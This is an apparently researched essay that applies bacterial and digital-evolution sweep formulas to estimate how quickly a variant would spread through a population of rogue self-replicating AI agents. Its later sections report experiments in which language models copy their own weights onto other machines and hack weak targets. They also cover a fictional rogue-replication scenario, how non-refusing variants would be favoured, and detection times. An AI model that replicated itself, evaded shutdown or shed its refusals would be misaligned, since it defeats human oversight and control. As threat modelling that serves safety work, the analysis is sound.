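In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each from a single cell of the same strain, and the experiment is still running. Lenski describes the daily routine in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. A researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture, containing about five million cells, into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That is 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day, so 2,000 generations take about ten months. The cells have shown no sign of exchanging genes, so a mutation can spread only by descent.

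To measure an advantage, the researchers grow evolved and ancestral cells in the same flask for a day and count both types before and after. A harmless genetic marker makes their colonies different colours. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates, and the first mutations to take over raised it by about 10%. On a day when the ancestor multiplies by 100, such a mutant multiplies by 100^1.1, or 158. Its odds therefore rise by a factor of 1.58 and its log-odds by 0.46, or 0.069 per doubling.

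*Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* treats each day as one generation. The number of descendants a cell has in the next day's flask varies by chance, with a variance of about 2. The variance is the same in the Moran model, so Boenkost and colleagues' formula for the length of a sweep corrected for chance, (2/s)·ln(sN), applies. With s = 0.46 per day and N = 5 million, it predicts a sweep of 64 days, or 423 cell generations. The uncorrected formula gives 445 cell generations. Geneticists often replace N with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Here that is about 2.5 million, and using it would shorten the predicted sweep by only 20 cell generations.

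The frozen samples allow only an indirect check. Lenski's group froze cells every 100 generations in the early years, and the mutant in this example takes 63 to go from 10% to 90%, so most of a sweep could happen between two samples. From the way fitness rose, the group estimated that each population had about 3.7 sweeps in its first 2,000 generations, or one every 540. That interval includes the wait for a successful mutation as well as its spread, and later mutations had smaller advantages.

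The model can separate these effects. It assumes that each mutation adds less to fitness than the one before, and its parameters come mainly from 50,000 generations of fitness measurements. With a first gain of 11%, slightly above the measured value, it implies roughly this sequence:

| Residents' fitness (ancestor = 1) | Mutant's advantage per day | Wait for a successful mutation, in generations | Rise to dominance, in generations |
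|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.51 | 54 | 193 |
| 1.11 | 0.29 | 93 | 320 |
| 1.18 | 0.21 | 128 | 432 |
| 1.24 | 0.17 | 163 | 538 |

The four steps take about 1,920 generations in total, close to the pace that Lenski's group estimated. Both figures depend on fitness measurements from the same populations, so their agreement is a consistency check, not an independent test of the formula. The model also implies that sweeps became much slower. After 50,000 generations, when fitness had reached about 1.7, a new mutant would have had an advantage of only 0.03 per day and would have needed about 2,500 generations to become dominant.

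Calculations like these assume that an advantage over the ancestor carries over to competition with later residents. Lenski cites a test of this in one population, in which samples from 21 generations competed with the ancestor and with clones from four intermediate points. The results were consistent with one another. In a yeast experiment published in 1983, however, an early type replaced the ancestor and a later type replaced the early one, but the later type lost when it competed directly with the ancestor. Each takeover could have followed the sweep formula, yet adding up the advantages would have wrongly predicted that the later type would beat the ancestor.

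According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, an *E. coli* mutation that raised fitness by only about 1.4% still reached 97–100% of the population in 2,000 generations. If the population was the size of Lenski's and the mutation began in a single cell, the corrected formula predicts about 1,670 generations to reach 97%. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because mutations that raised fitness by 10% were sweeping through Lenski's populations over a similar period. A 1.4% mutation would have lost to them unless it shared a cell with one, in which case it would have spread at the stronger mutation's speed. Many cells could also have acquired the mutation independently, which would have shortened the sweep too.

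Some takeovers in the experiment stopped short of fixation. Lenski chose a medium with little glucose to limit the buildup of waste products, which might sustain a second type of cell as a minority. Even so, many of the populations, perhaps most, have at some point contained types that did better when rare. In one population, a lineage evolved the ability to consume citrate, another ingredient of the medium, and became the majority. Cells without that ability still persisted for more than 10,000 generations before they died out. The researchers restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier samples to find out why, but the extinction did not recur in any of them.

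### Mutations that rise and then fall

Beneficial mutations were so plentiful that several often spread at once and most of them died out. Lenski had thought that a fairly small population might instead produce clean sweeps, one after another. In the model where all beneficial mutations give the same advantage, only 24% of those that survive drift become dominant. In a second version, where the advantages vary, simulations of 50,000 generations averaged 19 successful mutations and about 92 cases in which one rising mutation eliminated another.

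Most of the losing mutations in these simulated populations never became common. On 79% of days, only one type made up at least 20% of the population, and three or more did so on fewer than 2% of days. A survey that could detect only types this common would therefore miss most of this competition and show what looked like a series of orderly replacements.

Genome sequencing can detect much rarer types, though usually not those below about 1%. *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* cites a 2017 study by Good and colleagues that found about 100 fixed mutations in 60,000 generations of the experiment, several times the number of successful mutations in the simulations. Hitch-hiking mutations account for some of the difference, and the modellers say their own count may be somewhat low.

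*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* tracked mutations in three evolution experiments. Of the mutations it identified, 74 (63%) declined after reaching a peak, and 42 of those 74 had disappeared by the end. The true failure rate among favoured mutations must be higher, since the study could not count those that disappeared before reaching a detectable level. Among mutations that exceeded 10% of the population, 91% shared a cell with at least one other, so it is hard to tell from a mutation's rise alone how much of the advantage is its own.

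Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*, saw a similar pattern over a longer period. Groups of mutations rose together to high frequency and then crashed. When favoured mutations are common, a variant's rising log-odds are therefore a poor predictor of a takeover. Suppose a variant in a population of five million has reached 1% and its log-odds are rising by 0.069 per generation. If that rate continues, the variant will reach a majority in another 66 generations, but the rate will hold only if no better variant is already spreading at a frequency too low for the survey to detect.

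### Programs that copy themselves in Tierra, Avida and sanda

Tierra and Avida, both from the early 1990s, are simulated worlds of short computer programs that copy themselves. In Tierra, the programs compete for processor time and for space in a shared memory. In Avida, each program has its own simulated processor, which runs faster if the program can perform certain logic operations on numbers. A program that evolves one of these operations can copy itself sooner, so its descendants tend to spread.

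*Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes* describes how programs copy themselves in sanda, a system of the same kind. A program searches for a marker at its end and calculates its length from the marker's position. It then reserves that much memory, copies its instructions there one at a time, and places the finished daughter in a site on a grid. Experimenters choose how often the copy instruction fails, and so set the mutation rate, which they can only estimate in bacteria. They can also inspect every program at any moment.

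In the Avida experiments of *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, programs that performed a logic operation gained a large advantage, but no operation reached fixation under the default settings. At the end, the average share of programs performing an operation was 84.5%. The paper attributes this to the mutation rate of 0.85 mutations per program per generation, which was high enough that many copies lost the operation. In 30 further experiments with 0.5 mutations per program, the average share rose to 90.0%.

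The equation for reversion predicts nearly the same improvement. A variant that reverts at rate v levels off at a share of 1 − v/s, so a final share of 84.5% implies that v is 15.5% of s. If v falls in proportion to the mutation rate, from 0.85 to 0.5, the share without the variant should shrink from 15.5% to 9.1%, leaving the variant with 90.9%. The measured share was 90.0%. The close match may be partly luck, because the standard deviation in the measured shares was about 15 percentage points and some operations may still have been spreading when the experiments ended. The result supports treating reversion as a limit on how far a variant can spread, but it doesn't measure sweep time.

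Position also matters in these systems when copies land only on neighbouring sites. A successful program is soon surrounded by its own descendants, and only those at the edge of the group can displace resident programs. *Propagation of Information in Populations of Self-Replicating Code* found that a faster-copying program in sanda spreads outward as a roughly circular wave.

When a variant spreads across a square grid as a wave, the sweep time grows with the square root of N instead of its logarithm. In the standard equation, the front moves at 2√(D·s) sites per generation, where D measures how far copies land from their parents. D is 3/8 if each copy lands on one of the eight neighbouring sites. With s = 0.1, the front advances 0.39 sites per generation. On a grid of a million programs, it takes about 1,300 generations to travel from the centre to the nearest edge and 1,800 to reach the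 corners, compared with about 240 for a complete sweep in a well-mixed population. Random losses at the front would slow it further. A grid with 100 times as many programs would take ten times as long to cross, while the logarithmic formula gives an increase of only 92 generations for a well-mixed population.

Agents that could rent a server anywhere would be close to well mixed. A worm that could infect only machines on its own local network would spread more like the programs on the grid, so (2/s)·ln(N) would underestimate its sweep time.

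### Self-replicating language models

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, carried out the closest experiment so far to a sweep among AI agents. The replicators were tiny language models that inherited a string of text. This string is a program that builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text. Given a fixed prompt, the trained model writes the string out again one character at a time. It draws each character at random from its predictions, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. The next generation starts from the new string and learns its own weights from it, rather than receiving its parent's.

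Most changes to a computer program break it. Hintze therefore added 48 lines that set the model's size, learning rate and length of training, and wrote the program to skip any of these lines that a mutation had garbled. Hintze deliberately chose poor starting settings. Only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies. Each of the 100 models in the population received the same computing budget, and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring.

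After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. The first appeared in generation 2, in a model that made 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, compared with 2 among 24 for the ancestor. The second appeared in generation 3, in one of that model's descendants, which made 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. All 88 working models in generation 16 carried both mutations, so the second took at most 13 generations to spread to all of them.

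The second mutation raised the number of exact copies per model from 12 to 21, an advantage of s = 0.75 over models with only the first. Since the generations are separate, the formula predicts that a sweep through 100 models takes 2·ln(100)/ln(1.75), or about 16 generations. This is too long because only about ten of the 100 models worked when the mutation appeared, so it started in about 10% of the working models. Going from one working model in ten to 87 in 88 should take about 12 generations, in line with the observed limit of 13. The agreement is rough, since each count comes from the offspring of a single model and the population was small enough for chance to matter throughout. Such a large advantage was possible because the ancestor copied itself so badly, so it doesn't indicate how much advantage one capable agent might have over another.

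An earlier run shows why s has to count only copies that work. In that run, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they replicated. A mutation destroyed one model's settings so that it barely trained, which made it extremely fast. This type supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17, but its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in generation 18. Because the mutant produced no working copies, its s was −1 despite its speed.

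Hintze also tried using the weights as the inherited material, with each model writing a program that copied its weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations accumulated damage until they died out. Another 12 populations survived because a mutation turned the line of code that made the random changes into a comment, which the computer ignores. Models with this mutation took over because none of their copies were defective. Every copy was then identical, so evolution stopped.

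In another test, Hintze followed a single lineage whose inherited string contained 100 facts that had no effect on which offspring survived. After 300 generations, mutations had altered 26 of the string's lines, and the model answered 84 of 100 questions about the facts correctly, down from all 100. A sweep through a million agents with s = 0.1 takes nearly 300 generations. If agents copied their files this imperfectly, a founder's goals or habits could hitch-hike to high frequency and still become garbled in many of its descendants.

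The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a real pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. The parent generated text, and the child trained from scratch to imitate the parent's predictions. Making a child with two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. The child learned to reproduce the inherited program well, but on standard benchmarks it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that a child trained on ten billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows and would take 10 to 16 days to make. On one consumer card, one generation of 100 such children would take about four and a half years. Even a sweep as short as the tiny models' 12 generations would then take more than 50 years. With a separate card for every child, it would take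 about six months.

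## Sweep times for rogue AI populations

Estimating how many days or years a sweep would take among rogue AI agents requires the length of a generation, the number of agents and the variant's replication advantage. Experimenters have timed AI models copying themselves between computers, and scenarios and past networks of hijacked devices suggest possible population sizes. Nobody appears to have measured the advantage, so the estimates here use values from 1% to 50%.

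### Copying time and generation length

Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, expect that a population of replicators built on small models may take days to double. This is a projection, but one of their experiments suggests why copying could take so long. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). If installing a new copy took 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, which is a guess, an agent running at that speed would need about three days.

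In another experiment, a self-copying program started on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the program reached all eight machines in four of five trials when it used GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the fifth trial it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The same article says that GLM-5.2 did the copying and that the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters. Small models could not complete the whole process themselves in these tests, so the eight installations may not be eight agents that could each copy themselves.

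Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system project Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the researchers had left the target machines open. Anthropic's researchers largely agree with the last point. Saxton reports that they call their results an upper bound for that reason, and quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". These objections mainly concern whether a rogue population could get started. They also imply longer generations, since agents would take longer to find machines they could use. They don't change the number of generations in a sweep if the variant's advantage stays the same.

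Other tests used faster hardware. In 2025, Black and colleagues concluded that the best models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they passed many of the component tasks. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes and that a chain of three took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Fifty minutes is therefore a reasonable round figure for a fast copier.

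That figure also comes from favourable conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately weak targets. Experts interviewed for the article said moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues say the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers, a step they did not test. Their largest model was about 119 gigabytes. Uploading it over a home connection at 10 megabits per second would take 26 hours, and if each generation took that long, a sweep of 276 generations would last ten months.

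Failed attempts lengthen a generation too. The most reliable of the models that copied their own weights succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, excluding runs in which it refused the task. If every attempt took 50 minutes, an agent would make a working copy every 150 minutes on average. A sweep of 276 generations would then take 29 days, compared with 9.6 days if every attempt succeeded. Another model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At 6%, the sweep would take about five months.

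Once agents have filled all the machines they can reach, a new copy can start only when another agent disappears, so a generation lasts as long as the average agent does, however fast agents can copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If agents lasted ten days on average, 276 generations would take 7.6 years, even if each agent could copy itself in 50 minutes. Fast copying therefore produces a fast sweep only while there are machines left to occupy or while something removes agents about as quickly as they multiply.

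### Possible population sizes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced rogue replication as a separate threat in 2024, describing agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario subtitled "Rogue Replication Timeline", the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and multiply to about 100,000 by November. Early in 2027 a stronger model leaks, replaces most of them and brings the total to about a million. November 2026 has passed, apparently without any public report of a rogue population of about 100,000.

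Hijacked household devices give a similar order of magnitude. The Kimwolf network had more than two million devices at its peak, according to 华尔街见闻, many of them cheap TV boxes. If each copy of the model needs 15 boxes, two million could run about 133,000 copies. N is the number of agents, so N here is about 133,000. Using the number of boxes instead would add 54 generations to the estimated sweep time when s is 0.1.

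Companies already run thousands of agents at once under their own control. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI used about 10,000 on a single mathematics problem. The calculations below use populations of a thousand, a million and a hundred million. The largest is close to the maximum for agents on cheap hardware, because at 15 boxes per copy it would need 1.5 billion boxes.

### Sweep times from the standard formula

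The next table gives sweep times for these populations, calculated as (2/s)·ln(N) generations and converted using a fast generation of 50 minutes and a slow one of three days. For s = 0.5 it uses 2·ln(N)/ln(1 + s), because the simpler formula assumes continuous growth and would give 55 generations for a million agents instead of 68.

| s | Agents | Generations | At 50 minutes each | At 3 days each |
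|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,382 | 48 days | 11 years |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 96 days | 23 years |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 3,684 | 128 days | 30 years |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 138 | 4.8 days | 1.1 years |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 276 | 9.6 days | 2.3 years |
| 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 368 | 12.8 days | 3.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 34 | 1.2 days | 3.4 months |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 68 | 2.4 days | 6.7 months |
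| 0.5 | 100,000,000 | 91 | 3.2 days | 9.0 months |

The times in the table range from just over a day to 30 years. Both extremes are consistent with published research on copying speeds, because no measurement of s rules out either. In the middle case, with a million agents and an advantage of 10%, the variant would stay below 1% of the population for 3.2 days at the fast rate and nine months at the slow rate.

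A sweep takes much longer than population growth. Growing from one agent to a million requires 20 doublings. If the population doubles every generation, that takes about 17 hours with 50-minute generations, or 60 days with three-day generations. A sweep at s = 0.1 takes about 14 times as long. The ratio is 2·ln(2)/s, which depends on neither the population size nor the length of a generation. Unless s is very large, a rogue population would therefore probably reach its limit before a new variant became common in it. After that, agents would be competing for occupied machines, and the pace of the sweep would depend on how long agents last.

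A type that is already fairly common needs much less time to spread than one that starts with a single agent. In the *AI 2027* scenario, 70% of the rogue AIs try to earn income, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% aim at destruction. If the destructive AIs had a 10% advantage over all the others, they would grow from 3% to half of the population in 35 generations and reach 99% in 81. At three days per generation, that is about three and a half months to a majority and eight months to 99%, whether there were 100,000 agents or a million.

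### The million-agent case with corrections

The estimate of 276 generations leaves out chance, repeated mutation and growth. The next table shows their effects for a million agents and s = 0.1.

| Assumptions and end point | Generations | At 50 minutes each | At 3 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections, all but one agent | 276 | 9.6 days | 2.3 years |
| Chance included, last resident gone | 242 | 8.4 days | 2.0 years |
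| Chance and the average wait at u = 10⁻⁷, last resident gone | 352 | 12.2 days | 2.9 years |
| No corrections, 99% | 184 | 6.4 days | 1.5 years |
| Repeated mutation at u = 0.001, 99% | 91 | 3.2 days | 9 months |
| Variant arises among 1,000 agents that then grow to a million, 99% | 121 | 4.2 days | 1.0 year |

Chance shortens the average sweep by an eighth. At the slow rate of three days per generation, nine in ten successful sweeps would last between about 1.8 and 2.3 years. The wait for a variant that survives averages 110 generations, which adds 11 months at that rate, and it could easily be twice as long.

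When the change is easy to make, repeated mutation halves the time needed to reach 99% of the population, although that row describes the spread of a trait rather than a single lineage.

Population growth helps a variant that arises early. The last row uses the earlier example, in which residents double every generation for ten generations and the population then stays at a million. Its calendar times assume that generations stay the same length after growth ends. If agents on occupied machines instead lasted ten days, the first ten generations would take a month at the slow rate and the remaining 111 would take three years.

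If the population grew steadily by 5% per generation, the variant would still take 184 generations to reach 99% of it. By that time, a million agents would have become more than seven billion, so a limit on machines would almost certainly end the growth before then.

Teamwork could make the growth rate depend on the number of agents, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. They measure time in joint attempts to acquire more computing resources and do not estimate how long an attempt takes. Getting a time in days from their model therefore requires measuring that duration and the number of agents gained and lost per attempt. They point out that published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of no more than 16 agents, far fewer than the 10,000 that OpenAI has run at once.

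### Which inputs matter most

The choice between a generation time of 50 minutes and one of three days changes the sweep time more than any of the corrections does. Each input below is varied on its own, starting from a million agents with s = 0.1, and ranked by the ratio of the longest resulting sweep time to the shortest.

| Input | Range | Longest time ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a generation | 50 minutes to 3 days | 86 |
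| Advantage, s | 0.01 to 0.5 | 41 |
| Mutation rate, u, counting the wait | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ | 14 |
| Population size, N | 1,000 to 100,000,000 | 2.7 |
| End point | 99% or all but one agent | 1.5 |
| Chance | included or left out | 1.1 |

The order of the first two depends on the ranges chosen. An average lifespan of ten days would raise the first ratio to 288, and extending s down to 0.001 would raise the second to about 400. The mutation rate also has no firm lower limit, so a very rare change could take indefinitely long to arise. The number of agents is uncertain by a factor of 100,000, but this changes the sweep time by less than a factor of three.

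An unclear definition of the variant's advantage can affect the estimated sweep time almost as much as the choice of end point. The three meanings of "10% faster" compared earlier gave sweep times that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

The two largest uncertainties are the advantage, s, and the length of a generation. A sweep's length in days depends on s divided by the generation length in days, which is approximately the difference between the two types' daily growth rates. A 10% advantage with a three-day generation gives about 0.033 per day, as does a 1% advantage with a generation of about seven hours. An investigator who could measure that difference directly would not need to know s or the generation length.

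### Why 84% against 45% does not give s

The Anthropic experiments provide the most tempting published figure for s. Nolan reports that small models set up a model on a new machine 45% of the time at first, and up to 84% once they had inherited notes from earlier copies. The ratio of these rates is 1.87, an apparent advantage of s = 0.87. With that advantage, a sweep through a million agents would take 44 generations, or a day and a half at 50 minutes each.

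The calculation is wrong because it compares agents from different generations. The selection coefficient compares two types running at the same time and competing for the same machines. If every agent inherits useful notes, all lineages improve together. A lineage that made up 1% of the population when the success rate for copying was 45% would still make up 1% when the rate reached 84%. The improvement would make the population grow faster but wouldn't cause a sweep.

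To measure s with this kind of test, researchers would have to run copies with and without notes side by side. The advantage would start at zero, since the first agent has no notes to pass on, and grow as notes accumulated. Its final size would also depend on whether the notes contained general advice or only solutions for the test machines. The 84% figure is the best result among the later generations, so it probably overstates the typical gain.

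Even a fair comparison would measure only one step in making a copy. Suppose an agent retries setup until it succeeds. At a 45% success rate it needs 2.2 tries on average, and at 84% it needs 1.2. If finding a machine takes as long as nine tries, the total time per copy falls from 11.2 tries' worth to 10.2. The agent then makes copies only 10% faster, so s would be about 0.1 despite the 87% improvement in setup success. If finding a machine took almost no time, s could approach 0.87.

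Notes might also spread between lineages, in which case the note-keeping habit could become universal while the mix of lineages hardly changed.

The copying chain in the experiments of Air and colleagues gives a copying time but no information about s. Each replica received the same model weights and original prompt as its predecessor, so there was no variation for selection to act on. Hintze makes the same point about all exact copying of weights, describing it as replication without evolution.

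### Rough comparisons between models

A few of Air and colleagues' other results come closer to a selection coefficient, because different models attempted the same task. On one type of processor and against one target, excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 16 of 48 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 4 of 31. Qwen3.6-27B thus succeeded 2.6 times as often. If everything else were equal, that would mean s = 1.6 and a sweep through a million agents in 29 generations.

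Other things may not be equal, because the two models may take different amounts of time per attempt and they did not compete with each other for machines. The number of successes is also small. A standard 95% confidence range for the ratio runs from just under 1 to about 7, so the data are consistent with the first model having no advantage.

An inherited difference in how often agents refuse to replicate might produce a large advantage. In the third stage of the tests, a larger Qwen model refused 327 of 421 requests to replicate and succeeded in 6 of the other 94. A variant that never refused and otherwise performed as well would leave about 4.5 times as many copies per request, which corresponds to s = 3.5 and a sweep of 18 generations. This estimate assumes that the refused requests were no harder than the accepted ones, and that an agent loses its turn when it refuses. A rogue population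 would also probably contain few agents that still refused, since they leave few descendants.

Comparing newer models with older ones gives even larger ratios. When instructed to install the same open model on a target, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (released May 2025) succeeded in 2 of 36 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) in 29 of 36. Like the figures for inherited notes, these show progress over time, but here the older and newer models could in principle operate side by side. If only success per attempt mattered, agents directed by the newer model, with 14.5 times as many successes, could replace the others in about ten generations.

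This makes the slowest sweeps in the tables doubtful as predictions. A variant with a 10% advantage and a three-day generation needs more than two years to take over, while the two Claude models appeared nine months apart. Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. An agent that switched to a better model could gain an advantage much larger than 10%, and its descendants would interrupt the first variant's sweep. The single-variant calculation works best when the sweep finishes before the next large improvement becomes available.

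### Data that would yield s

The direct method would be to start two types of agent in equal numbers and have them compete for the same places, as in the competitions in Lenski's experiment with bacteria.

A network of eight machines is too small to measure a replication advantage reliably in one competition. In the Moran model, a variant with a 10% advantage that starts on four of the eight machines eventually takes over all of them 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a variant with no advantage. Distinguishing the two reliably would take roughly 200 competitions. With 1,000 machines, one run of 20 generations would be enough to estimate a 10% advantage to within about 5 percentage points. That run would last 17 hours if each generation took 50 minutes, or 60 days if each took three days.

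Such an experiment would also create the kind of population researchers want to prevent, so it would need strict isolation. Hintze ran replicating programs in a sandbox that gave them no network access and prevented them from starting other processes or reading one another's files. This protected the host computer and ensured that copying happened only through the process Hintze was studying. Agents that search for machines over a network would need a closed network.

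Researchers could calculate s without a competition by measuring success and loss separately. Crawley and Tanaka's model uses the probability that an attempt succeeds, the number of agents each success adds and the fraction of agents lost during the time an attempt takes. They treat these as averages for the whole population, but researchers would need them for each type to calculate s. Suppose each attempt takes 50 minutes, each success adds one agent, and residents succeed 20% of the time and lose 20% of their number per attempt. If the variant succeeds 22% of the time and has the same losses, its advantage is 0.02 per attempt. A generation is five attempts, so s is 0.1, and the sweep takes 48 days.

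Researchers would need about 6,500 attempts by each type to have an 80% chance of telling a 22% success rate from a 20% one at the usual standard of significance. Air and colleagues ran just over 1,000 experiments in total, spread across many models and conditions. If the variant succeeded 30% of the time instead of 22%, about 300 attempts by each type would be enough.

If a rogue population already existed, investigators could use surveys to estimate how fast a variant was spreading. Suppose they found the variant in 1% of agents and, ten days later, in 2%. Its log-odds would have risen by 0.070 per day. At that rate, a full sweep through a million agents would take 393 days. The investigators would need the length of a generation only to convert the rate into s, and they could estimate that length from, for instance, the times at which successive copies started.

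The surveys would not have to find every agent, or even find both types equally well. If a variant hides better, so that surveys are half as likely to find its agents as those of the other type, its observed odds are half the true odds on both dates. The error cancels when investigators subtract one log-odds from the other. If they get better at finding the variant between surveys, the error does not cancel, and the variant would seem to spread faster than it really did.

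Sample size is a harder problem when the variant is rare. If 1,000 agents are examined on each date, a rise from 1% to 2% means finding the variant in 10 agents and then in 20, which is too small a difference to rule out no change. With 10,000 agents on each date, the estimated length of the sweep would be between about 290 and 600 days. Surveys of only 1,000 agents would give a narrower estimate once the variant reaches half the population, but by then it would have been spreading for more than six months. The same rate of spread would then take it from 50% to 67% in ten days, and the estimate would be between about 310 and 530 days.
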